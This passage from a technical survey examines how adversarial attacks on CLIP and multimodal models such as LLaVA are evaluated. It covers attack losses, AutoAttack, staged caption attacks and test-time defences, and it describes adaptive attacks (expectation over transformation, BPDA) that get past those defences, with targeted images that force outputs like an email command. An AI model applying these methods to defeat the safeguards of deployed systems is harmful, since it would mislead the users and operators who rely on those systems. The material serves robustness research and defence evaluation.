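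The checkpoints are set at fractions of the run, so a 1,000-step attack keeps its largest step size for at least 220 steps, while a 100-step attack may reduce it after 22. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. An attack planned for 1,000 steps and stopped at 100 can therefore be weaker than one planned for 100.

Even this automatic rule needed adjusting for multimodal models. Schlarmann and Hein found that the attack on OpenFlamingo was stronger with an initial step size of ε instead of 2ε, and Schlarmann and colleagues kept that change when they tested FARE.

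### The choice of loss

Most attacks on classifiers raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image x is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here z_i is the model's raw score for class i, before the model turns it into a probability. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial image is close by.

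Suppose a model gives a photograph raw scores of 10 for cat, 7 for dog, 4 for fox and 1 for car. The probability of cat is 95%, and an attack can use the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change how the model ranks the classes for any image, so its decisions and its true robustness stay the same. But the probability of dog falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

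Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, was enough to make the attack work much better. (This is a simple case of gradient masking, which the section on attackers who know the defence takes up.)

Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, where "logits" means the raw scores:

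$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-c}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here c is the score of the correct class, r is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the cat photograph, the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. The loss is positive only when the model picks a wrong class.

Croce and Hein compared attacks with different losses on 43 classifiers trained for robustness. With cross-entropy, the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often strongest lowered average robust accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered it to 54.0%. APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore reduced accuracy more than changing the step rule did on these models.

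### What AutoAttack covers

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with nine target classes.
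- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Square Attack is useful when a model's gradients are misleading, because it needs only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes Square Attack, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10 percentage points. Some of these papers had tried to follow published advice on evaluation, so Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence.

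The set of attacks suits image classifiers that always give the same output for the same image and whose gradients are easy to compute, but many multimodal systems don't fit this description.

A randomised defence, such as one that adds noise to the image, can give a different loss each time the same image is tested. APGD may then store an image as its best so far only because one random draw happened to give a high loss, and its count of successful steps depends partly on chance. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws at every step, which multiplies the computation required.

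Some defences run their own optimisation on each input, so the attacker has to pass gradients through every step of that optimisation or find a good approximation. If the evaluator runs AutoAttack on the underlying model and only then switches the defence on, they have tested the defence only against a transfer attack.

The DLR loss does not fit free text either, because it compares scores in a fixed list of classes and a caption has no such list. Some classification tasks also have too few classes for it. Schlarmann and colleagues had to leave it out on PCAM, which has only two.

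### A staged attack for models that write text

For captions and answers, attackers usually run APGD on the negative log-probability of a reference text. Schlarmann and Hein used one reference per image in their main tests and ran 500 steps, the most they could run. Using a single reference weakens the attack because many different captions or answers can be correct. If the attack lowers the probability of "a man on a couch", the model may write "a person sitting on a sofa", which still scores well against the image's other references.

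Schlarmann and colleagues therefore replaced the single run with a staged attack. For captions it works as follows.

1. Run APGD for 100 steps against one of the image's five reference captions, with 16-bit numbers (half precision).
2. Score the new caption. If its CIDEr is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k (another set of captioned photographs), count the image as broken and stop attacking it.
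3. Repeat with the other reference captions on the images that remain.
4. Attack the survivors once more with 32-bit numbers (single precision), starting from the perturbation that had lowered the score most and using the same reference caption.

Question answering follows the same plan with the five most common human answers, and an image drops out only when its score reaches zero. The remaining images then undergo targeted attacks that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". An untargeted attack only pushes the model away from one answer, possibly towards another correct one, whereas "Maybe" is almost certain to be wrong.

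Higher precision makes the attack slower but stronger, probably because very small gradients round to zero in 16 bits, as in the example with the cat. Dropping images from later runs once the attack has broken them reduces the number of steps. Five runs of 100 steps on 500 images would take 250,000 steps. If the first run breaks 400 images, the other four runs need at most 40,000 steps, for a total of at most 90,000.

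Schlarmann and colleagues compared the two attacks on OpenFlamingo with 200 images per dataset. These are the results at 4/255.

| Encoder and task | Older single attack | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE⁴, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| CLIP, VQAv2 questions | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| FARE⁴, VQAv2 questions | 29.8% | 21.4% |

The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, and the older one took more than five hours. Evaluators often check an attack by confirming that it breaks the undefended model. This check is necessary, but an attack can pass it and still be too weak to test a defended model. In the table, the older attack reduced undefended CLIP's captioning score to 2.9 but overstated FARE⁴'s score by a factor of about 2.5.

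### The same models under two attacks

Malik and colleagues report results under both a single attack and an ensemble for every encoder they put into LLaVA. The single attack is one APGD run of 100 steps in half precision against one reference answer, and the ensemble follows the staged approach. Both use a budget of 8/255 here, and the captioning score is the average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k.

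| LLaVA's vision encoder | Captioning, single | Captioning, ensemble | VQAv2, single | VQAv2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5.06 | 1.09 | 26.34% | 0% |
| FARE⁴ | 38.98 | 13.03 | 35.72% | 19.12% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on attacked ImageNet images | 20.32 | 7.26 | 25.66% | 13.18% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.10 | 41.57 | 45.26% | 37.60% |

Every score in the table is lower under the ensemble than under the single attack, although the models and the budget are the same. On VQAv2, undefended CLIP answers about a quarter of the questions correctly under the single attack and none under the ensemble.

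The weak attack also produces a wrong ranking of the models. Under the single attack on VQAv2, undefended CLIP scores slightly higher than the adversarially trained ViT-B/16, which would suggest that adversarial training had achieved nothing. Under the ensemble, ViT-B/16 scores 13 points higher than CLIP.

A weak attack doesn't always exaggerate a defence's advantage. On captions, FARE⁴'s lead over CLIP shrinks from 34 points under the single attack to 12 under the ensemble. On VQAv2, it grows from 9 points to 19, because the single attack overstated CLIP's robustness even more than FARE⁴'s. So we can't correct an old result by subtracting a standard amount from it.

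Even without the ensemble's results, a reader could suspect that the single attack was too weak. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst-case score cannot rise as the budget grows. Yet on TextVQA, CLIP's score under the single attack rose from 6.20% at 4/255 to 6.52% at 8/255. The difference is small enough to be noise, but doubling the budget did not make the attack more effective.

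The pattern is clearer in another version of LLaVA, in which Malik and colleagues retrained the whole language model. With undefended CLIP, this version scored 34.7% on VQAv2 at 2/255, 34.8% at 4/255 and 33.8% at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues' staged attack reduced their own undefended LLaVA to 2.9% at 2/255.

Malik and colleagues changed the number of references and the precision together, so their results do not show which mattered more.

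### Defensive prompts under a stronger attack

A defence can also look good only because it was first tested against a weak attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewording the prompt makes undefended multimodal models more robust, but their attack was a single APGD run. Rewording would be an attractive defence, since it needs no training and adds almost no computation.

Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble at 8/255. They tried four changes to the prompt: a warning that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation, a statement that it did contain one, a random string of characters and a random sentence. These changes now produced marginal gains for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

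This would be expected if the attack has already removed the useful information from the image vectors, because no instruction to the language model can restore it. It also fits the finding that the same prompts gave some additional benefit to models with robust encoders, where more of that information survives. Even the remaining gains are uncertain, since Malik and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the modified prompt might find images that get around it.

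### Checking that an attack has converged

An attack has converged when more effort no longer lowers the score. The most direct check is to run it for longer. In Schlarmann and Hein's table, the score was still falling between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, so even the longest run gives only an upper estimate of robustness.

Stopping an attack too early can make a model look more robust than it is, as the targeted attacks in the FARE paper show. With perturbations limited to 2/255, a 10,000-step attack broke the undefended LLaVA in 25 of 25 cases for every target text. A 500-step attack succeeded in only 59.3% of cases overall, ranging from 7 of 25 for a command to send an email to 25 of 25 for an insult. A defence that did nothing would therefore have appeared to block about 40% of the 500-step attacks.

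At 4/255, however, 500 steps were enough for the attack to succeed every time. The number of steps an attack needs therefore depends on the budget and the target text, and probably on the model. An evaluator has to repeat the check in each setting and, most importantly, on the defended model.

A robustness score can be too high even after it has stopped falling. In Croce and Hein's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off at a poor solution whichever step size they chose, while APGD found a higher loss on the same models, so it helps to vary other parts of the attack too.

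Restarting an attack means running it again from another random point and keeping the worst result for each image. Suppose an adversarial image exists and each run has a 30% chance of finding it. Five independent runs have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of finding it, so measured robustness should drop noticeably between one run and five. If it barely drops, either few adversarial images remain to be found or every run is failing for the same reason.

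Changing the loss helps tell these two cases apart, because an attack with vanishing gradients fails from every starting point. For text, the evaluator can change the reference answer or switch from an untargeted to a targeted attack. Malik and colleagues did this kind of check on their adversarially tuned AdvXLCLIP-L model by adding two attacks from another family, C&W and a smoothed variant. The scores were consistent with those under APGD.

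Varying the perturbation budget ε is another way to check the attack. The model's score should fall steadily as ε grows, and should approach chance once the attacker can change the pixels almost freely. If the model still does well at that point, the attack is not working properly.

Attacks with the same number of steps can differ in strength, although papers often equalise step counts to make a comparison fair. The older attack on OpenFlamingo, which had 500 steps in the 2023 tests, left FARE⁴ with a CIDEr of 55.6. The staged attack, built from 100-step runs, left it with 21.7. Those runs differed in their reference captions, starting points and precision, which a step count does not measure.

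Using the same number of attack steps for every model can also favour one of them. If one defence breaks completely after 100 steps and another would need 1,000, a 100-step test ranks them by how long they take to break. Robust accuracy concerns whether an adversarial image exists within the perturbation budget, however long it takes to find. It is fairer to attack each model until its score stops falling, even if the number of steps differs. The staged attack already does something similar, because most of the later computation goes to images that resist the early runs.

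## How do test-time defences claim to keep clean accuracy?

Test-time defences act on each image as it arrives, without changing CLIP's trained weights. If a defence leaves a clean image unaltered, CLIP classifies it exactly as it would without the defence. Most designs therefore use a gate to check whether each image looks attacked, and correct only the images that do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP gets 62% of clean images right and would get 46% right if the defence corrected all of them. A gate that wrongly flags one clean image in ten lowers clean accuracy by about 1.6 points instead of 16. The gate also limits robustness, because an attacked image it misses goes through uncorrected.

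In published results, test-time defences mostly reduce clean accuracy by between one and six points, far less than adversarial fine-tuning does, and some of the reported robust accuracies are very high. The problem is that researchers mostly measured robust accuracy by attacking CLIP without the defence, then switching the defence on afterwards.

### Counterattacking images that hardly move

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattack (TTC). They noticed that a little random noise moved the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call this false stability and measure it with a drift ratio:

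$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Here φ is CLIP's image encoder and n is the noise. TTC handles each image x as follows.

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and compute τ.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. If τ is below 0.2, run a few steps of PGD, again within 4/255, to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
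4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, add the result to the image and classify it.

If the noise moves an embedding of length 10 by 2.6, τ is 0.26 and the image passes. If the noise moves it by only 1.2, τ is 0.12 and the counterattack begins. With two steps, the average gives 2% of the weight to the starting noise, 12% to the first step and 87% to the second.

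The counterattack uses no label, so it has no information about which class is correct. Xing and colleagues suppose that the attack traps the image in a small region where CLIP misclassifies it, and that leaving this region usually restores the correct answer. They explain false stability by saying that PGD follows the directions that change the embedding most, and that random noise rarely points in those directions. This argument is incomplete, because the same is true of random noise in a clean image. Their measurement of τ on 100 images from each of 16 datasets is better evidence.

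The threshold sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The next table gives averages over the 16 datasets for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, where the attack uses 10 steps of PGD at 1/255 and the defence uses two counterattack steps. Without a defence, the encoder scores 61.5% on clean images and 2.7% under attack.

| Threshold for τ | Clean | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.6% | 4.6% |
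| 0.10 | 61.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.15 | 61.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.20 | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.30 | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| 0.40 | 47.8% | 44.5% |

A higher threshold sends more images to the counterattack. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 27 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, because most of the extra images have been attacked. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only 5 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, because the extra images in that range are mostly clean.

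At the chosen threshold of 0.2, TTC lowers clean accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, but this includes a gain of 10.7 points on EuroSAT's satellite images, which plain random noise also produces. The average loss on the other 15 datasets is about 2.6 points. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls by 10.3 points. Random noise alone lowers it by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the loss comes from counterattacks on clean images that the gate wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-10, TTC has the same clean accuracy as plain random noise, so the gate seems to flag almost no clean images, and the loss of 3.9 points comes from the noise that TTC leaves on images that pass.

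Stronger attacks need more counterattack steps. For attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps, which gave 20.6% robust accuracy. Average clean accuracy fell to 56.0%, and on ImageNet it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. The user has to choose the number of steps before knowing how strong an attack will be, and loses clean accuracy even if no attack comes. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attack is unknown.

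TTC also works on top of adversarial fine-tuning. At 1/255, it raised the robust accuracy of a FARE encoder from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.1 points, but it raised TeCoA's robust accuracy by only 2.5 points. Fine-tuned encoders react much less to small pixel changes, so the counterattack has less effect on them.

### Correcting the embedding or the prompt

TTC pushes an embedding away from its current position without aiming at any particular destination. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object to this and estimate a direction from altered copies of the image. ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction) makes five copies, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees to either side. It then compares their embeddings with the original:

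$$d_i=\phi(x)-\phi(x_i),\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i,\qquad \tau=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

This τ measures whether the five differences point the same way. It is 1 if they are identical, and about 0.45 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. Su and Balogh found that the differences are scattered for clean images and aligned for attacked ones. Rotating or mirroring an attacked image disrupts the perturbation, so the embeddings of the copies should all shift back towards the true class. If τ is above 0.85, ATAC adds 7 times the average difference to the embedding. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because it would move the embedding away from the copies, while the explanation requires a move towards them.

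R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning), another 2025 method, changes the text prompt instead. It makes many altered copies of each image, picks those on which CLIP is confident, and uses them to adjust the prompt's vectors for that image. It then combines the predictions for the copies, giving less weight to those whose embeddings are outliers. In Su and Balogh's tests it used 64 copies and one prompt update per image, which makes it slow.

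Su and Balogh compared the three methods on 13 datasets, again with ViT-B/32 and 10 steps of PGD, but with a perturbation limit of 4/255. TTC used five counterattack steps. They measured the times on a single graphics card and averaged them over six of the datasets.

| Method | Clean | At 4/255 | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6% | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| TTC | 58.7% | 19.7% | 20.7 |
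| R-TPT | 60.4% | 33.1% | 916.3 |
| ATAC | 60.2% | 80.9% | 18.4 |

ATAC's 80.9% cannot be a true robust accuracy, because it is higher than the clean accuracy. On Country211, a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC is right on 16.5% of clean photographs and 65.6% of attacked ones.

PGD raises the loss on the correct class, which moves the embedding away from that class's text, so a defence that reverses the movement recovers the correct answer. Su and Balogh tested this explanation on six datasets, where ATAC averaged 81.4% under the standard attack. When they raised the perturbation limit to 127.5/255, half the colour range, accuracy rose to 88.7%. When they stopped the attack as soon as CLIP's answer became wrong, accuracy fell to 54.1%. A targeted attack, which doesn't use the correct class, reduced it to 35.4%. All these attacks were still designed against CLIP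 without ATAC.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) has no gate and "purifies" every embedding by moving it towards the embeddings that ordinary images have. The faster version, CLIPure-Cos, raises the embedding's similarity to the unfinished text "a photo of a." in ten steps and takes 1.14 times as long as CLIP. CLIPure-Diff uses a component of the image generator DALL-E 2 to estimate how ordinary an embedding is, and takes 28 times as long. On ImageNet, CLIPure-Cos appeared to reach 76.3% clean and 72.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 74.9% clean accuracy for CLIP.

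Zhang, Bi and colleagues have since added a warning that their robust accuracy figures are not valid. Their attack was meant to use gradients through the purification steps, but a setting in the code cut off part of the gradient and so misdirected the attack. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, CLIPure-Cos kept 3.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CLIPure-Diff did much better under Square Attack but kept only 0.1% when they approximated the missing gradients.

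They also worked out that CLIPure-Cos kept its clean accuracy because its purification steps nearly cancel out. Its step size is 30, for vectors of length 1, so every step overshoots. Suppose an image's vector starts at 75 degrees to the vector of the unfinished text. The first step turns it by 88 degrees, which takes it 13 degrees past the text's vector. The second turns it back to about 69 degrees on its original side. After ten steps it is at about 58 degrees, still on that side, and it usually remains closest to the same class. Over 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos averaged 73.45% on clean images, compared with 73.48% for undefended CLIP.

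### Do attacked images move less or more than clean ones?

TTC's gate relies on attacked images being unusually stable. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that attacked images are more stable than clean ones only under weak noise, and then only slightly. As the noise gets stronger, the order reverses and attacked images move much further than clean ones. They saw this reversal with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Xing and colleagues had also measured the instability of attacked images under strong noise, but built their gate on the weak-noise signal.

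Both observations fit the idea that an attack puts an image in a small region with the wrong meaning. Weak noise leaves the image inside that region, so its embedding hardly moves, while strong noise pushes the image out. A clean image lies in a much larger region of similar meaning and stays there under either level of noise. The difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears in adversarially trained models, so the new gate is of little use for those models.

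The gate adds strong noise to a copy of the image and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves far, the gate passes the image to an existing defence such as TTC or R-TPT. Otherwise CLIP receives the original image, without the noise that TTC would have added.

*Beyond False Stability* summarises its results as the mean of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. On eight datasets with closely related classes, the gate raised this mean from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT. On ImageNet and four variants of it, TTC's mean rose from 56.1% to 66.2%, which is consistent with how many clean ImageNet images TTC's own gate gets wrong. But a mean of 71.4% could come from 80% clean and 62.8% robust accuracy, or from 72% and 70.8%, so it does not show how much clean accuracy the gate protects. The mean is also hard to compare across papers.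 In Su and Balogh's table, TTC's mean at the same budget is only 39.2%.

### The FPT-Noise claim

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, had already built a gate that uses two noise levels. It subtracts the embedding's movement under weak noise from its movement under strong noise:

$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n_{32})-\phi(x)\|_2-\|\phi(x+n_{4})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

The subscripts give the strength of the noise in steps out of 255. If τ is above 0.32, FPT-Noise treats the image as attacked and applies a counterattack like TTC's at full strength. For an image below the threshold, it checks whether the counterattack makes the image's embedding more than 12.5% longer. If so, the image was probably attacked, and FPT-Noise keeps the full counterattack. Otherwise it multiplies the counterattack by exp(10(τ − 0.32)), which leaves about 14% of it when τ = 0.12. Finally, FPT-Noise combines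 predictions for mirrored and cropped versions of the resulting image.

Deng and colleagues report that FPT-Noise raises average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86% on ViT-B/32 across 16 datasets, with an attack budget of 1/255, the smallest in common use. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points in that comparison, from 61.3% to 60.5%. They report a loss of 1.1 points, but that figure comes from a separate run of the PGD test. On the larger ViT-L/14, clean accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.6% and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 68.5%. The defence takes 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 26 for TTC.

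If AutoAttack had targeted the whole defended system, these figures would show that the trade-off nearly disappears at 1/255. However, Deng and colleagues say their evaluation assumes attackers who know the model's weights but are unaware of any test-time defence. They state this when introducing the PGD test, and the AutoAttack scores are consistent with the same assumption. FPT-Noise scores higher under AutoAttack (56.9%) than under 10 steps of PGD (55.1%), although AutoAttack is the much stronger attack. On STL-10, its accuracy is slightly higher under AutoAttack than on clean images.

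The comparison with other defences in that test is also partly unreliable. Hedge Defense, an older test-time method, scores exactly the same as undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, both clean and attacked, which suggests that the defence was never switched on.

The same test is evidence against TTC's gate. TTC's robust accuracy was 39.2% under PGD but 6.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. When Deng and colleagues replaced FPT-Noise's own check with TTC's stability check, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 56.9% to 10.4%, and clean accuracy fell by almost two points. Both attacks targeted undefended CLIP, so false stability seems to depend on which attack produced the image, even when the attack isn't designed to evade the check.

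### Fitting the correction to the image

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, object to a different part of these designs, the fixed strength of the correction. They start from AOM, a 2025 method that averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image to get an anchor, then moves the original embedding to the anchor and beyond. They found that the best amount of noise for the copies grows with the attacker's budget, which the defender does not know, and that clean accuracy falls as the noise grows. A fixed amount of noise is therefore either too little for strong attacks or enough to lower accuracy on clean images.

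ReACT-CLIP chooses the noise for each image from the distances d that its embedding moves under weak and strong noise:

$$r=\frac{d_{\text{strong}}-d_{\text{weak}}}{d_{\text{weak}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$$

σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the copies. If an embedding moves by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.3 under strong noise, r is 0.5 and σ is 0.051. If it instead moves by 0.1 and 0.5, r is 4 and σ is about 0.2, so the correction is much stronger.

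This rule would apply some correction even to a clean image, so ReACT-CLIP also needs a gate. Clean and weakly attacked images have similar values of r. To separate them, the gate adds to r a measure of how much CLIP's class probabilities change after a slight spatial alteration of the image. If the sum is below a threshold, ReACT-CLIP leaves the embedding unchanged.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues report about 60% robust accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, averaged over 12 datasets. They fitted the rule for σ to attacks on Caltech256, one of the 12, so that part of the test is not independent. The flat result is also a reason for caution, because we would expect accuracy under a real worst-case attack to fall clearly as the budget rises from 1/255 to 16/255. We would expect a flat curve if stronger perturbations of undefended CLIP are easier to recognise. Malik,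 Aremu and colleagues state that they generated the attacks before applying the defence, so the attack "does not observe the defensive intervention".

### Why an attack on CLIP alone is a transfer attack

Let D stand for everything the defence does to an image, and f for CLIP's classifier. Some defences also change the embedding or the prompt, but the point is the same. The first line below is the attack in most of these tests, and the second is a white-box attack on the system that people would actually use:

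$$\text{attack on CLIP:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

$$\text{attack on the defended system:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(D(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

An image from the first attack is a white-box adversarial image for CLIP, but against the defended system it is a transfer attack, because the search did not include D. This is true of both PGD and AutoAttack, since those names describe only how an attack searches. A stronger search on the wrong target may even make the image easier for the defence to detect, as ATAC's results at 127.5/255 suggest.

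Suppose CLIP classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack on undefended CLIP makes it misclassify all 600, and the defence corrects 400 of them. The evaluator reports 40% robust accuracy. This shows that the defence can repair those 400 perturbed images. But the evaluator has not searched for other perturbations of the same images, within the same budget, that may fool CLIP with the defence on.

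The main results for TTC, R-TPT, ATAC, ReACT-CLIP and, it seems, FPT-Noise come from attacks on CLIP alone. The attacks in *Beyond False Stability* also maximise either a loss on CLIP's own class scores or the change in its image features. The attack used to test CLIPure was supposed to include the defence, but a programming error left it out.

There is a reasonable case for testing this way. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, but an attacker often can't see what a company does to an image before or after CLIP processes it. Someone who posts perturbed pictures online, hoping to fool many unknown systems built on CLIP, would probably compute the perturbations using the public model. A defence that needs little compute and stops most of these pictures is useful even if a better-informed attacker could get past it. Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but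 doesn't know what the user does at test time. They acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular test-time defence may defeat it.

The case depends on the defence staying secret, which is hard to guarantee for a method with published code. An attacker who only suspects a defence can also try several perturbations and keep whichever one works. The 39.2% for TTC is therefore best read as accuracy against adversarial images made for undefended CLIP, and any comparison with other robust accuracies should label it that way.

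Stating what the attacker knows matters most when a table compares test-time defences with fine-tuned encoders. Xing and colleagues' attacker knows the weights of the model in use, so the attack on FARE is computed on FARE itself, but the attack on TTC is computed on CLIP without TTC. Under these attacks, TTC has 39.2% robust accuracy at 1/255 and FARE has 20.0%. But images made to attack ordinary CLIP barely affect robust encoders, as Schlarmann and colleagues found when they swapped one into LLaVA. On the images used against TTC, FARE would probably keep most of its 51.0% clean accuracy and could well be more robust than TTC. TTC would still be 8.7 points more accurate on clean images.

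## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Test-time defences look much weaker against attacks designed for them. Su and Balogh tested ATAC and TTC against such attacks at 4/255. Averaged over six datasets, robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 7.7% for ATAC and from 16.5% to 1.1% for TTC. Both defences still have the same small loss of clean accuracy, but most of the robustness they seemed to add is gone.

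These were adaptive attacks, which rarely require a new algorithm. They are usually PGD or APGD run against the whole defended system, with adjustments wherever the defence would misdirect the search.

### Building an attack around a defence

The attacker wants gradients from the final answer back to the pixels, through every step of the defence. If the defence only blurs or resizes the image, ordinary machine-learning software calculates these gradients automatically. Most defences include a step that makes them harder to calculate.

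Randomness is a common obstacle, because a step that helps against one draw of the noise may not help against the next. The remedy mentioned earlier, averaging the gradient over many draws, is called expectation over transformation (EoT). With m random draws r₁ to r_m, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(D(x,r)),y)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x,r_i)),y\big)$$

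Suppose a defence adds random noise, and the gradient for one pixel value averages +0.1 over that noise but varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and has the right sign 84% of the time. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so if every pixel behaves like this, a step based on one draw makes about 8% of the progress that perfect signs would allow. A step based on 100 draws makes about 68%, but takes 100 times as much computation.

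Other defences include a step with no usable gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Both 100 and 101 become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 100 to 105 changes the model's input by 16. To find such changes, the attacker runs the real rounding when computing the model's answer, but pretends that it left the value unchanged when computing the gradient. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works as long as the substitute used for the gradient behaves roughly like the real step.

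If part of the defence has no good substitute, the attacker can remove it, attack the simplified system and use the resulting images against the real one. The attacker can also use a method like Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

The loss also has to suit the defence. A gated defence corrects only the images that look attacked, so an attacker can either fool CLIP with an image that looks clean enough for the gate to leave alone, or find one that CLIP still gets wrong after correction. The ordinary loss on undefended CLIP is not designed for either approach.

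### Gradient masking and its warning signs

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say that a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an image does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them. Noise, rounding, and raw scores so large that the gradient vanishes can all cause gradient masking.

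A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse must be searching badly. For example, Square Attack broke CLIPure-Cos after a misdirected gradient attack had failed.

Another warning sign is accuracy that stays above chance when there is no limit on the perturbation, since the attacker could then replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Robust accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget is just as suspicious. Over 13 datasets, ATAC scored 60.0% under PGD at 1/255 and 80.9% at 4/255. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method, its average on six datasets rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. These tests used accurate gradients, but of CLIP without ATAC. The search misses adversarial images and produces the same symptom whether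 a defence distorts the gradient or the evaluator computes it for the wrong system.

Evaluators can also test the attack directly, using a method that Zhang and colleagues credit to Zimmermann and co-authors. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every test image is certain to have a differently classified image nearby. The attack from the original evaluation should then succeed on every image. If it fails on some, it is too weak to support any claim about the real model.

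### A long record of broken defences

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke 13 more defences. Most of the designers of those 13 had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

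Test-time defences have done no better. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested nine of them on image classifiers. None clearly improved the classifier, and some made it both slower and less robust. One of the nine was Hedge Defense, which Xing and colleagues describe as the defence most similar to TTC.

These counts don't give the probability that a new defence will fail, because the defences weren't a random sample. Tramèr and co-authors chose theirs partly as teaching examples. Still, among defences without a proof of robustness, Zhang and colleagues know of only one kind that has held up, adversarial training. That is a reason to start with low expectations of a defence that doesn't involve training on attacked images.

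### Taking one defence apart

For example, Zhang and colleagues targeted "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence for image classifiers by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It looked unusually attractive because it had high clean accuracy, needed no adversarial training and used only one pass through the network per image.

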